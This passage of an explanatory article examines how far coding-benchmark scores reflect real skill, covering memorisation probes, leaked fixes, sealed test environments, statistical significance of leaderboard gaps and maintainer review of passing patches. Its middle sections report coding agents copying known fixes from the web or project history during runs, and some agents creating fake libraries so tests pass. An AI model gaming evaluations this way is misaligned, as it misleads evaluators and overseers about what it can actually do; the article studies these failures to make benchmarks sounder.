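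To look for contamination more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in the set. GPT-5 could see each task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. Over 15 turns it tried different prompts, sometimes writing the first words of the reply itself, to draw out details that the other model had not been given. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information had appeared. When the recall looked strong, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. OpenAI published one example from each model:

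| Model | Task | What the prompt contained | What the model reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | django-11451 | The ID and part of one sentence of the description | The file, the method and the exact new condition |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | astropy-13236 | The ID and a summary of the change | The file, the method, and a comment and the code below it, word for word |
| Gemini 3 Flash | django-11099 | The ID only | Details of the description, the new code and its line number |

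The Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence of memorization than the GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash examples. The fix for the Astropy task deleted the lines that Opus 4.5 quoted, so any agent can read them in the starting code. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced code that did not exist before the fix.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the probe shows that the models had seen some of the benchmark in training, but not how much. On SWE-Bench Pro, the same method found fewer and milder cases, and no model produced a complete gold patch word for word.

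### How much familiarity raises a score

A model that can recall a fix might have solved the task without recalling it. For django-11099, the description as Gemini recalled it already includes the corrected expression, so a model with no memory of the fix could have copied it from the description. Conversely, a model may benefit from having seen a fix that it can't recite. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 of the nearly impossible tasks because of memory, that added 6.2 points to its score, but OpenAI showed its evidence for only one of them.

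Later scores are even harder to explain by skill alone. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports a top score of 97.00% on SWE-bench Verified in September 2026, which leaves 15 tasks unsolved. OpenAI's audit had found 82 flawed tasks, so the model must have passed at least 67 of them. It may have guessed some of the unstated details, memorized others or looked them up, and the score can't show which.

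In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the effect of familiarity by disguising the projects. They renamed files, functions and classes (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reworded the issue, and reordered and rewrote code near the fix without changing what it did. The pass rates of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. The largest fall was on 300 tasks picked because models had shown the clearest signs of remembering them. Rewording the issue alone had little effect, but renaming alone lowered the pass rates of the three models tested this way by 6.0 to 7.4 points.

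The disguise might simply have made the code harder to understand, since `LedgerSuite` is a poor name for a set of database queries. To check, the researchers gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 19 of them (17.27%) both with and without the disguise. On SWE-bench Verified, the same model had solved about a quarter fewer tasks with the disguise. A similar loss here would be only four or five tasks, which chance could hide. The number of steps the agent took is better evidence. The disguise increased it by 76% on SWE-bench Verified but by only 8% on the new tasks, so unfamiliar names seem to matter most when the model knows the original ones.

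Knowing a project is also different from knowing a particular fix. Someone who uses a model to work on Django benefits from its knowledge of Django, and it would be odd to call that cheating. But they might be disappointed by its work on a company's private code, which it hasn't seen.

### Solutions in the task description

People who report bugs often suggest how to fix them. In *SWE-Bench+*, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) examined 251 SWE-bench patches that were written by an agent using GPT-4 and had passed all their tests. For 82 of them, or 33%, the solution was in the issue or the comments below it. The issue for one SymPy task, sympy-16669, contained the exact code needed.

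If all 82 counted as failures, the agent's score would fall from 10.9% to 7.4%. This is an upper limit on the effect, because the agent might have solved some of those tasks without the hint. The researchers also assumed that the agent could read the comments, and an agent that sees only the issue would find fewer answers. When they also removed the patches that had passed because of weak tests, 91 patches were left, or 4.0% of the benchmark.

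Newer benchmarks have less of this problem. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) checked and repaired the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro and recorded leaked solutions as the main defect in 22 of them. One description told the agent which block of code to change, so they rewrote it to state only how the program should behave. Reviewers rejected claims of leakage more often than claims of any other defect. This is understandable, because a description that states everything the tests require can look much like one that gives away the answer.

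### Copying the fix during the run

An agent with internet access can search for the original fix. Some benchmarks also supplied each project's full history, including the later change that fixed the bug, so an agent could find the fix without going online. Copying the fix is a form of reward hacking, which means earning credit for a task without showing the ability the task is supposed to measure.

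In June 2026, Cursor, which makes coding tools and its own models, published Jain's study of this behaviour, *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*. Cursor had another agent read the records of 731 SWE-Bench Pro runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting, without telling the agent which runs had passed. The agent judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful runs. In 57% of all runs, the model found the fix on the public web, and in 9% it found the fix in the project's history.

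Cursor then removed the history, blocked the internet except for software package downloads, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, the largest drop in the study and one Cursor had little reason to exaggerate.

Opus 4.8's score of 87.1% represents about 637 solved tasks, and the model copied the fix for about 401 of them. If it had been unable to solve any of those 401 on its own, it would have scored about 32% without copying. Instead it scored 73.0%, which suggests that it could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks for which it had copied the answer. Dan and colleagues found something similar with another leading model, which had copied published solutions on 351 of the tasks it solved. It still solved 237 of those once GitHub was blocked.

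Part of Opus 4.8's fall may have come from losing access to useful documentation. But the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point under the same restrictions, so documentation probably wasn't essential to most tasks.

Copying can also change which model looks better. Cursor ran the same comparison on SWE-bench Multilingual, whose tasks cover several programming languages:

| Model | Open environment | Sealed environment | Fall in points |
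|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Composer 2.5 goes from second place among these four models to last, and Opus 4.6 goes from last to second.

Jain concluded that copying is far more common in newer and more sophisticated models, although GPT models did not show the same increase. The trend may not be that simple, because when Dan and colleagues left the internet open, the newer Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5% of its runs. The two teams used different set-ups, and Cursor found that a model tried to copy more often when instructed to keep working without stopping.

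Other teams found the same weakness. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that Datacurve, which built the competing benchmark DeepSWE, had caught Claude reading solutions in SWE-Bench Pro's project histories. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says all four agent benchmarks it used were vulnerable to some degree, through project history or web searches. The models' developers removed the history before testing and found no significant copying in the runs.

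In mid-June 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents because some models had copied solutions from project histories. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the switch raised GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex program from 65 to 76 points, ahead of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code at 73. The change in score doesn't measure the effect of copying, because the tasks changed too.

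### How models reached 80% with 30% of the tasks broken

OpenAI reported that leading models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro and that about 30% of its tasks were broken. If the broken tasks were all impossible to pass, no model could have scored more than about 70%.

Part of the explanation is that some broken tasks are too easy. As the previous section showed, only about 170 have faults that could make a correct program fail. The best model must have passed at least two dozen of those, and probably passed more. If it failed a tenth of the other 561 tasks, it passed about 82 of the 170.

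A model can pass some of these tasks by guessing, since programmers often choose predictable names. When given no hints in the hint experiments described earlier, GPT-5.6 Luna solved 55.9% of the tasks that depended on new names. That doesn't prove the model was guessing, because it may have remembered some of the names.

There is less evidence that models pass this benchmark from memory. OpenAI's probe found only rare and mild recall, but it covered three models, and later models may have been trained on more of the benchmark.

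Copying would explain the high scores most directly. The original fix contains every name and value that the tests require, so an agent that copies it passes even the unfair tests. In the open environment, Opus 4.8 passed about 637 tasks, which must include at least 76 of the 170 unfair ones. In the sealed environment it passed about 534, a total it could have reached without passing any unfair tasks. It probably did pass some, which would mean it failed more of the fair ones, but its score is no longer surprising.

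The repairs by Dan and colleagues also suggest that many of these tasks were blocked by their descriptions. They report on 27 tasks whose instructions they corrected. Every set-up they tried had failed 18 of these before the repair. One description did not say that a program should drop ".app" from an application's name, although a test required it. Once the description did, all five systems they compared solved the task.

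Copying is therefore the best-documented reason for scores above the apparent limit. Its share of the 80.3% is unknown because OpenAI didn't name the model behind that score, and some models copy much less than others. Copying also doesn't explain most of the progress since leading models scored 23.3%, because Opus 4.8 still scored 73.0% when it could not look up the answers.

Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of the tasks, many because of faults in the grading software. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the remaining 642 in a sealed environment. These tasks are therefore solvable, but the model may not have solved them all by reasoning, because the fixes were public before any of the tested models existed.

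### Using tasks newer than the model

A model can't have memorized a problem that was published after its training data ends. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) therefore collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces contests and labels each with its contest date. It tests a model only on problems released after the model's training cutoff, or after the model's own release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. By May 2024 it contained 511 problems from a year of contests, with an average of 17 tests each.

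Release dates can also help detect contamination. GPT-4o did considerably worse on LeetCode problems released after its cutoff in late 2023, and DeepSeek's model did worse on those released after August 2023. *Perish or Flourish* (2026) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. In Java, GPT-4o passed 52.0% of the tasks released before its cutoff but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its Scala score dropped from 35.8% to 21.6%, while its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are rarer in training data, stayed flat. If the later tasks were just harder, scores should have fallen in all four languages, although the OCaml and Haskell scores were already low and had less room to fall.

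A drop in scores after the cutoff still doesn't prove memorisation. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, gave five models forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the older questions, though they couldn't have memorised any of the answers. Models know more about the period close to their cutoff, and that legitimate knowledge produces the same pattern as memorisation.

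Zhang and Stadie recommend comparing the model with a similar one that has not seen the older material. Suppose one model scores 20 points lower on problems from after its training cutoff than on older ones, while the comparison model scores 8 points lower on the same problems. Memory would then account for about 12 points of the drop, provided the two models would otherwise have declined equally.

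The absence of a drop doesn't show that a benchmark is clean either. In *Test of Time* (2025), a language model reworded 400 LiveCodeBench problems without changing their solutions, and the drop disappeared for both models tested. The rewording may have stopped the models from recognising the old problems, but it may also have hidden the drop while the models kept some of their advantage.

Dated tasks also become too old to test newer models. According to *USA* (2026), version 6 of LiveCodeBench ends in April 2025, so it has no new problems for a model trained on data from 2026. The last public set of LiveCodeBench Pro, a harder successor, covers July to September 2025, according to *Beyond Passing Tests*. SWE-rebench and SWE-bench-Live still add tasks taken from software projects. Someone has to keep collecting and checking new tasks, and each new model can be tested only on the latest ones.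 A recent date also doesn't stop an agent from looking up the answer during the run.

### Private tasks, sealed environments and audits

Keeping tasks private makes it harder for them to enter training data. Morph, a vendor of AI coding tools, reports on its *SWE-bench Pro* page that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led Scale AI's own rankings in September 2026, scoring 61.5% on the public tasks and 51.5% on tasks built from private company code. Familiarity with the public tasks could explain the 10-point gap, but the private tasks may just be harder, and outsiders can't check whether they are.

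Even when a benchmark's tasks are private, their solutions may be public. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced DeepSWE with FrontierCode, whose current version has 132 unreleased tasks set in real open-source projects. Its graders still have to check whether an agent has found the original change online.

Sealing the environment deals with that problem directly. In Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* runs, agents have no network access, and Epoch removes all project history from after the issue. The CAIS version of SWE-Bench Pro hides the history and blocks GitHub, but its developers warn that their fixes may be incomplete. A list of blocked sites works only if it includes every site where a solution might appear, so Dan and colleagues block everything except the connection to the model.

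Their stricter approach led some agents that could not download a library to create a fake one, and their work passed when the tests ran in the same container. Dan and colleagues now copy each patch into a fresh container before grading, which exposes such fakes unless they are part of the patch itself. Sealing the agent's container also makes the work less realistic, since programmers normally read documentation and search for similar problems, and it does not stop a model from using what it remembers from training.

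The alternative is to let the agent use the internet and then inspect what it did. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes this approach for FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench. Automatic checks and language models review the records of passing runs, and a run scores zero if the agent obtained the solution from outside. On Terminal-Bench, the agent may read a library's documentation. It may also search for the answer, fail to find it and then solve the task. Allowing internet access keeps the conditions realistic, but the score depends on the reviewer's judgment, and a model that recalls a fix may leave no trace of it in the record.

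Auditing and sealing can also give very different scores for the same model. If Cursor had given Opus 4.8 zero for every copied fix, the model would have scored about 32% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 73.0% in the sealed environment. The 32% is the share of tasks the model solved without copying when the answers were available. The sealed score is a better estimate of how many tasks it could solve without access to the answers.

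## How many tasks it takes to separate two close models

A benchmark's tasks are a small sample of the tasks its builders could have chosen, and a model's answers are a sample of the programs it could have written. Two equally good models will therefore usually get different scores, even with perfect tests and no copying. A lead is evidence that one model is better only if it is larger than the leads that chance often produces.

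### Two kinds of chance error

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates the two sources of noise. Data noise comes from the choice of tasks. If model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly and model B answers 52, another 100 questions of the same kind could easily favour A, even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question. This is because the number of correct answers typically varies by about five between sets of questions.

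Prediction noise comes from the model's varying answers to the same task. Running the benchmark several times measures this noise but not data noise, because the tasks stay the same. Wang objects to error bars based only on repeated runs, such as those Terminal-Bench's developers published. They would be appropriate if the evaluator cared only about those particular tasks, as with a list of famous open problems. Someone choosing a model to fix bugs in their own software must account for both kinds of noise.

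### The standard error of a score

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in a score. To calculate it, count a solved task as 1 and a failed one as 0, and let p be the model's pass rate. A result of 1 differs from the average by 1 − p and occurs with probability p. A result of 0 differs from it by p and occurs with probability 1 − p. The variance, which is the average squared difference, is therefore

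p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p)

Averaging over N independent tasks divides the variance by N, and the standard error is its square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / N)

If a model solves half of HumanEval's 164 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.25/164), or 3.9 percentage points. This includes the noise from the builders' choice of tasks and from the programs the model happened to write.

At 50% accuracy on HumanEval, each model's score has a standard error of 3.9 points. The variances of two independent scores add when one is subtracted from the other, so their difference has a standard error of √2 × 3.9, or 5.5 points. By convention, a difference is significant if equally good models would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. For a reasonably large benchmark, that means more than 1.96 standard errors, so one model has to lead by about 11 points, or 18 tasks.

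### Comparing the models task by task

That calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different tasks. Both models usually attempt the same tasks, and a task that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. A paired comparison uses the difference between the models' results on each task, so the effect of an unusually hard or easy set of tasks on both models largely cancels out.

Wang uses a simple theory to estimate how much cancels. Both models have the same chance of passing any particular task, and that chance is close to 0 or 1 for most tasks (a beta distribution with parameters p and 1 − p). Data noise and prediction noise then each account for half of the variance p(1 − p). When one score is subtracted from the other, the two data halves cancel and the two prediction halves add up, which brings the variance back to p(1 − p). The standard error of the difference is therefore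 about the same as that of a single score:

SE(A − B) ≈ √(p(1 − p) / N)

On HumanEval at 50% accuracy, this lowers the required lead from 11 points to about 8. Real models don't have identical chances on every task, but Wang checked the rule on more than 100,000 pairs of models and found it works well for most benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. It fails for some closely related systems, such as two SWE-Fixer entries, one of which filtered existing answers instead of generating new ones.

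The rule is useful when only the total scores are available. With the results for each task, one can test the difference directly. Suppose that two models attempt HumanEval once each:

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 100 tasks | 12 tasks |
| A fails | 6 tasks | 46 tasks |

A solves 112 tasks and B solves 106, a lead of 3.7 points. The 146 tasks on which they agree don't help to decide which is better. Of the other 18, A solves 12 and B solves 6. If the models were equally good, each of these 18 tasks would be like a coin toss. The chance of at least 12 heads in 18 tosses is 11.9%, so the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction is 23.8%. This is the p-value of the exact McNemar test.

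A lead of this size would therefore not be unusual between equal models. A would need to win at least 14 of the 18 disagreements, a lead of 6.1 points, for the p-value to fall below 0.05. But the result doesn't show that the models are equal. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1.4 to 8.7 points, so A could be much better than B.

### Averaging repeated attempts

Making several attempts at each task and averaging the results reduces prediction noise but not data noise. Wang gives these figures for two typical models at 50% accuracy on HumanEval:

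| Comparison | Standard error of the difference | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Totals only, one attempt per task | 6 points | 11 points |
| Totals only, many attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one attempt per task | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

Comparing two models on the same tasks removes most of the data noise, and averaging over several samples per task removes the prediction noise, so the two methods work best together. Averaging helps more when there is more prediction noise. On CRUXEval, a benchmark that asks models what a piece of code does, data noise was larger than prediction noise at a temperature of 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, though the total was about the same.

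A few attempts provide much of the benefit. If data noise alone has a standard error of 1.5 points, in the middle of Wang's range, the required lead falls as follows:

| Attempts per task | Significant difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 points |
| 2 | 5.8 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points |
| 10 | 3.7 points |
| Unlimited | 2.9 points |

Five attempts at each of 164 tasks take 820 runs per model. Using those runs on 820 different tasks of the same kind would lower the required lead to 3.4 points, slightly better than the 4.3 points needed when repeating the original tasks. New tasks reduce both kinds of noise, but somebody has to write and check them, so repeating attempts is usually less work.

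Averaging helps most when the models are closely related. Wang describes a comparison on SWE-bench Verified between two models trained from the same starting point. Data noise was only about a sixth as large as prediction noise. With one answer per task, the better model led by 1.7 standard errors, which is not significant. Averaging over five successive saved versions of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

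With enough attempts, even a trivial difference between two models can become statistically significant. If one model had a 60% chance of solving each task and another had 61%, enough attempts would show that the second was better, although few users would notice the difference. It is best to decide in advance how large a difference would matter, then plan the evaluation to detect it.

### The number of tasks needed

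Rearranging Wang's rule gives the number of tasks at which a lead of d becomes significant, with one attempt per task:

N = p(1 − p) × (1.96 / d)²

For a 2-point lead at 80% accuracy, this comes to 0.16 × (1.96/0.02)², or about 1,540 tasks. But if A's true lead is 2 points, its measured lead will be below 2 about half the time, and a benchmark of this size would then miss the difference. Having an 80% chance of detecting it (80% power) requires replacing 1.96 with 2.80, which gives about 3,140 tasks. Halving the lead to 1 point would quadruple both numbers.

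Most coding benchmarks are much smaller. The table applies the rule to two models that each solve about 80% of the tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Smallest significant lead | True lead with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 113 | 7.4 points | 10.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 6.1 points | 8.8 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 3.5 points | 5.0 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro, public set | 731 | 2.9 points | 4.1 points |
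| SWE-bench | 2,294 | 1.6 points | 2.3 points |

A benchmark of hard tasks still needs many tasks to separate two close models. Once models solve a fair share of the tasks, the usual statistics apply, however difficult the tasks are. Wang acknowledges that solving one famous open problem would be impressive by itself, because the chance of doing so by luck is close to zero.

Near the top of the scale, the standard error shrinks, but so does the largest possible lead. A perfect model would differ from one that solves 159 of HumanEval's 164 tasks on only five tasks. If two models were equally good, five differences would all favor the same model 6.25% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. HumanEval therefore can't show with one attempt per task that any model is significantly better than one scoring 97%. A larger benchmark can still separate models at that level.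 *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97.51% at writing code for 1,006 contest problems, leaving 25 unsolved, which is more than enough to show that a perfect model is better.

### Rankings that stronger tests reversed

Several studies in earlier sections reported that better tests changed the ranking of models. These changes are often too small to show which model is really better.

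The reversals that Liu and colleagues found with EvalPlus's extra tests are based on one answer per task. WizardCoder-CodeLlama's two-task lead over ChatGPT on HumanEval+ can't be significant, since the p-value would be 0.5 even if the models agreed on every other task. Phind-CodeLlama's six-task lead would be significant only if ChatGPT had solved no task that Phind-CodeLlama failed. If ChatGPT had solved one, the split would be 7 to 1 and the p-value would be 0.07.

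The order didn't change in the models' averages over 200 sampled programs per task, which have much less prediction noise:

| Model | 200 samples, HumanEval | 200 samples, HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.6% | 67.0% |
| ChatGPT | 69.4% | 62.5% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 61.6% | 54.5% |

The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two open models ran at the best of four temperatures (0.2), while ChatGPT ran only at 0.8. Low temperatures usually help when each program is scored separately, so the difference in temperature may explain part of Phind-CodeLlama's lead, though it can't explain why WizardCoder-CodeLlama did worse than ChatGPT.

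There is better evidence that the extra tests affected the two models differently. They rejected 16 of ChatGPT's previously accepted programs and 7 of Phind-CodeLlama's. The p-value is 0.09 if those programs were all for different tasks, and below 0.05 if the two models' rejected programs had at least three tasks in common. The evidence is weaker than these p-values imply, because the pair stands out among 26 models for having changed order.

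UTBoost, the earlier effort to add tests to SWE-bench, produced similar reversals. Yu and colleagues report that an IBM agent and SWE-agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped 30th and 31st place on SWE-bench Lite. The IBM agent's scores correspond to 71 of 300 tasks solved before the change and 67 after it, while SWE-agent's correspond to 69 both times. Neither two-task gap can be significant.

SWE-ABS's stronger tests moved TRAE from first to fifth place on SWE-bench Verified. But the original top five were only 2.4 points apart, and on 500 tasks a lead had to be about 3.5 points to be statistically significant. On the stronger tests, TRAE scored 62.2% and the new leader, live-SWE-agent, scored 65.4%. This 3.2-point gap is also too small to be significant, because at this level of accuracy a lead has to be about 4.2 points.

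The number of agents that change rank is a poor measure of how much a ranking has changed. When Yu and colleagues applied UTBoost's tests to the same 30 agents, scores fell by only 0.7 points on average, yet 24 agents changed rank. The correlation between the old and new ranks was still 0.98, compared with 0.82 for the SWE-ABS tests.

TRAE's patches passed the new tests on fewer tasks than live-SWE-agent's did, but it is uncertain whether this would happen again with 500 other tasks or a second set of patches.

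### The top of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench's maintainers publish the result of every submission on every task, which makes paired tests possible. In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the exact McNemar test to compare each pair of adjacent entries in the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified. They used the leaderboard as it stood in July 2026, with submissions from 2023 to 2025. None of the 29 differences was significant, and the smallest p-value was 0.545.

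The agents in these pairs typically differed by one task in their totals but disagreed on 61, meaning that only one of the two solved the task. To separate them, one agent would need to solve about 39 of those 61 tasks and the other 22, a lead of 17 tasks or 3.4 points. This is close to the 3.5 points from Wang's rule. The two leading agents each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other did not.

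The top ten agents all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51, which left 164 tasks to tell them apart. Removing tasks with identical results makes an evaluation less expensive to run but not more informative. Keeping only the 209 tasks on which the top 20 differed increased the range of the top 30 scores from 8.8 to 18.7 points, but there were still no significant differences between agents with neighbouring scores, because a paired test already ignores tasks on which two models agree.

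Adding more tasks of the same kind would be very inefficient. For the closest leading pairs that were not tied, the median number of tasks needed to separate a pair was about 26,000. Tasks that bring out a consistent difference would be far more useful. If two agents disagreed on 54 of every 500 tasks and one won 60% of the disagreements, about 900 tasks would be enough to separate them.

On the original SWE-bench, the same test found a significant difference within 14 of 23 neighbouring pairs. That benchmark is much larger, and its entries' scores ranged from 0.2% to 52.6%, so the gaps were also much wider. The typical gap was 42 tasks. A benchmark may therefore track progress well over several years and still be unable to rank this year's best models.

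*Coding Agents Have Converged* recommends reporting groups of similar agents instead of exact ranks. In its example, an agent joins the current group unless it is significantly worse than the group's leader, which divides the top 30 into groups of 8, 12 and 10. The boundaries are partly arbitrary because the last agent in one group may be almost identical to the first in the next. Agents in the same group also aren't necessarily equally good.

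### When the tests are wrong as well

The calculations so far assume that every verdict is correct. Let a be the share of wrong programs that the tests accept and r the share of correct programs that they reject. If a model's programs are correct on a share p of the tasks, its measured score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + p(1 − a − r)

When a and r are the same for two models, the first a disappears from the difference between their scores:

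measured gap = true gap × (1 − a − r)

With a = 15% and r = 5%, a true gap of 2 points becomes a measured gap of 1.6 points. The required number of tasks is proportional to the inverse square of the gap, so the benchmark needs about 1/0.8², or 1.6, times as many. For the 2-point example at 80% accuracy, the bare threshold rises from about 1,540 tasks to 2,500, and the number for 80% power rises from about 3,140 to 5,100. With these error rates, 500 tasks are about as informative as 310 tasks with perfect tests, so repairing the tests can help as much as adding hundreds of tasks.

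Unequal error rates are a more serious problem because they can put the wrong model ahead. If HumanEval+ classifies the programs correctly, HumanEval's original tests accepted 27% of ChatGPT's wrong programs but only 13% of Phind-CodeLlama's. Those extra false accepts gave ChatGPT a three-task lead on HumanEval, although it wrote six fewer correct programs than Phind-CodeLlama.

More tasks would not have corrected this, because they reduce chance error but not the difference in false-accept rates. If the same pattern had continued, ChatGPT's mistaken lead would have become statistically significant at about 2,300 tasks. A significance test can show that a difference in test results is likely to repeat, but it can't detect whether the tests favor one model.

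### Tasks from the same project

The standard error formula also holds only if tasks are independent. SWE-bench's 850 Django tasks provide less evidence about a model's general ability than 850 tasks from different projects would, because a model that is good at working with Django has an advantage on all of them.

Wang's rule doesn't correct for correlation between tasks in the same group, but the earlier formula for correlated tests can be used here too. If N tasks are split into equal groups of m, they are equivalent to about N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent tasks, where ρ is the correlation within a group. SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks from 12 projects, or about 42 per project. With a correlation of only 0.02, they would be equivalent to about 275 independent tasks, and the smallest significant lead at 80% accuracy would rise from 3.5 to 4.7 points. The real correlation may be higher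 or lower, and unequal group sizes reduce the equivalent number of independent tasks further.

One way to account for it is to resample whole projects. A program repeatedly draws a random set of projects, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the models from all the tasks in those projects. The middle 95% of the results form a 95% confidence interval for the difference.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) uses both this method and the McNemar test. Its benchmark, BOBA-Bench, has 280 tasks from 140 projects. Each task is a chain of 20 requests in which the model builds on its own earlier code, and it counts as solved if the final code passes all the hidden tests. On the first attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 187 chains and Claude Opus 5 solved 170. Opus 5.5 solved 38 chains that Opus 5 did not, and Opus 5 solved 21 that Opus 5.5 did not. The McNemar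 test gives a p-value of 0.036 for this difference if the chains are independent. But resampling projects gave a confidence interval of 0.0 to 11.9 points for the 6.1-point lead, so the result was no longer clearly significant.

### Comparing many models at once

At a 5% significance threshold, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good models will show a difference by chance. Ten models form 45 pairs, so even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would differ significantly on average.

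The Holm correction keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the comparisons at or below 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 45 comparisons, the smallest must be no more than 0.05/45, or about 0.001, the next no more than 0.05/44, and so on until one exceeds its limit. On BOBA-Bench, 26 of the 45 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 17 after it. Opus 5.5's lead over Opus 5 was no longer significant after the correction. Among the top 30 on SWE-bench Verified, the correction reduced the number of significant differences from 194 to 41 out of 435.

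A company that decided beforehand to compare its current model with one possible replacement doesn't need the correction for multiple comparisons that someone searching the whole leaderboard for surprising differences would need.

### Which leaderboards separate their top models

Cuadron and Gupta compared BOBA-Bench with other benchmarks that test long sequences of changes. They counted how many pairs of models differed significantly, without correcting for multiple comparisons:

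| Benchmark | Graded units | All pairs | Neighbouring pairs | Pairs in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOBA-Bench | 280 chains | 26 of 45 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 10 |
| SlopCodeBench, strict score | 196 checkpoints | 27 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |
| SWE-Milestone | 98 milestones | 9 of 105 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 10 |

A fourth benchmark, SWE-Chain, could not be tested because its published results are averages over 12 chains from a single run, with no measure of how much they vary.

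The table makes BOBA-Bench look better than the others partly because the researchers used a paired test for it and an unpaired test for the rest. They had results for each chain on their own benchmark, but only total scores for the others. With the unpaired test, BOBA-Bench separates 20 pairs instead of 26, and the p-value for Opus 5.5 against Opus 5 rises from 0.036 to 0.16. Scores on BOBA-Bench also cover a wide range, from 38% to 67%, whereas every model scored below 14% on SWE-Milestone.

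The table's results appear in one appendix of the paper, but according to another, the calculations need revision before they can support claims about significance. One reason is that SWE-Milestone's scores are averages across projects, so multiplying them by 98 doesn't give the number of completed milestones. The paired results for BOBA-Bench don't have this problem. For the other two benchmarks, the safest reading is that the published totals don't establish an order among the top models, though the models may still differ.

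Even on BOBA-Bench, the middle of the ranking varies between attempts. GLM-5.3 was 2.5 points behind GPT-6.1 Sol on the first attempt, but 0.9 points ahead on average over eight attempts. Wang recommends that leaderboard maintainers publish the result for every task, ideally with several attempts at each, so that anyone can run a paired comparison and see how much of a lead could be due to chance.

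## What passing the tests does not show

A large benchmark with sound tests can show that one model's programs pass more often than another's. But functional tests check only whether a program does what its description specifies. They don't measure whether other programmers can read the code or whether an attacker can exploit it. They also can't detect missing work that no test covers. Several research groups have used other methods to regrade work that passed its tests.

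### Whether maintainers would accept the code

The maintainers of an open-source project review each proposed change, or pull request (PR), before they merge it. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, describes a study in which four maintainers reviewed 296 patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers work on scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

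METR didn't tell the maintainers which patches came from AI. It asked them to judge each patch as they normally would, but not to object to missing tests, because nobody had asked the agents to write any. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, and accepted only 68% of them even though the projects had merged them all.

METR treats the 68% acceptance rate for human patches as the equivalent of a perfect score. The five models passed the tests on about 56% of their 475 attempts. The share that the maintainers would merge was 34.9 points lower, or about 21%, so they accepted about 37% of the passing patches. Dividing by 0.68 raises this to 55%, so METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches even after allowing for inconsistent reviewing. The adjustment is imprecise because it depends on only 47 human patches. Their true acceptance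 rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted figure anywhere from 68% down to 46%.

The reviewers rejected some patches mainly because they did not fix the problem or broke other code, and better tests could catch those false accepts. Other patches worked, but the reviewers rejected them mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's standards, which no functional test would detect. Claude Opus 4, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on similar numbers of the 95 tasks (60, 61 and 63), but GPT-5 did substantially worse than Anthropic's models on code quality.

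The comparison with human patches is not quite fair to the agents, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the quality problems, and newer models may do better anyway. The study shows that pass rates on SWE-bench Verified overstated how much of the 2024 and 2025 models' work was ready to merge, but not that these models were incapable of writing acceptable code.

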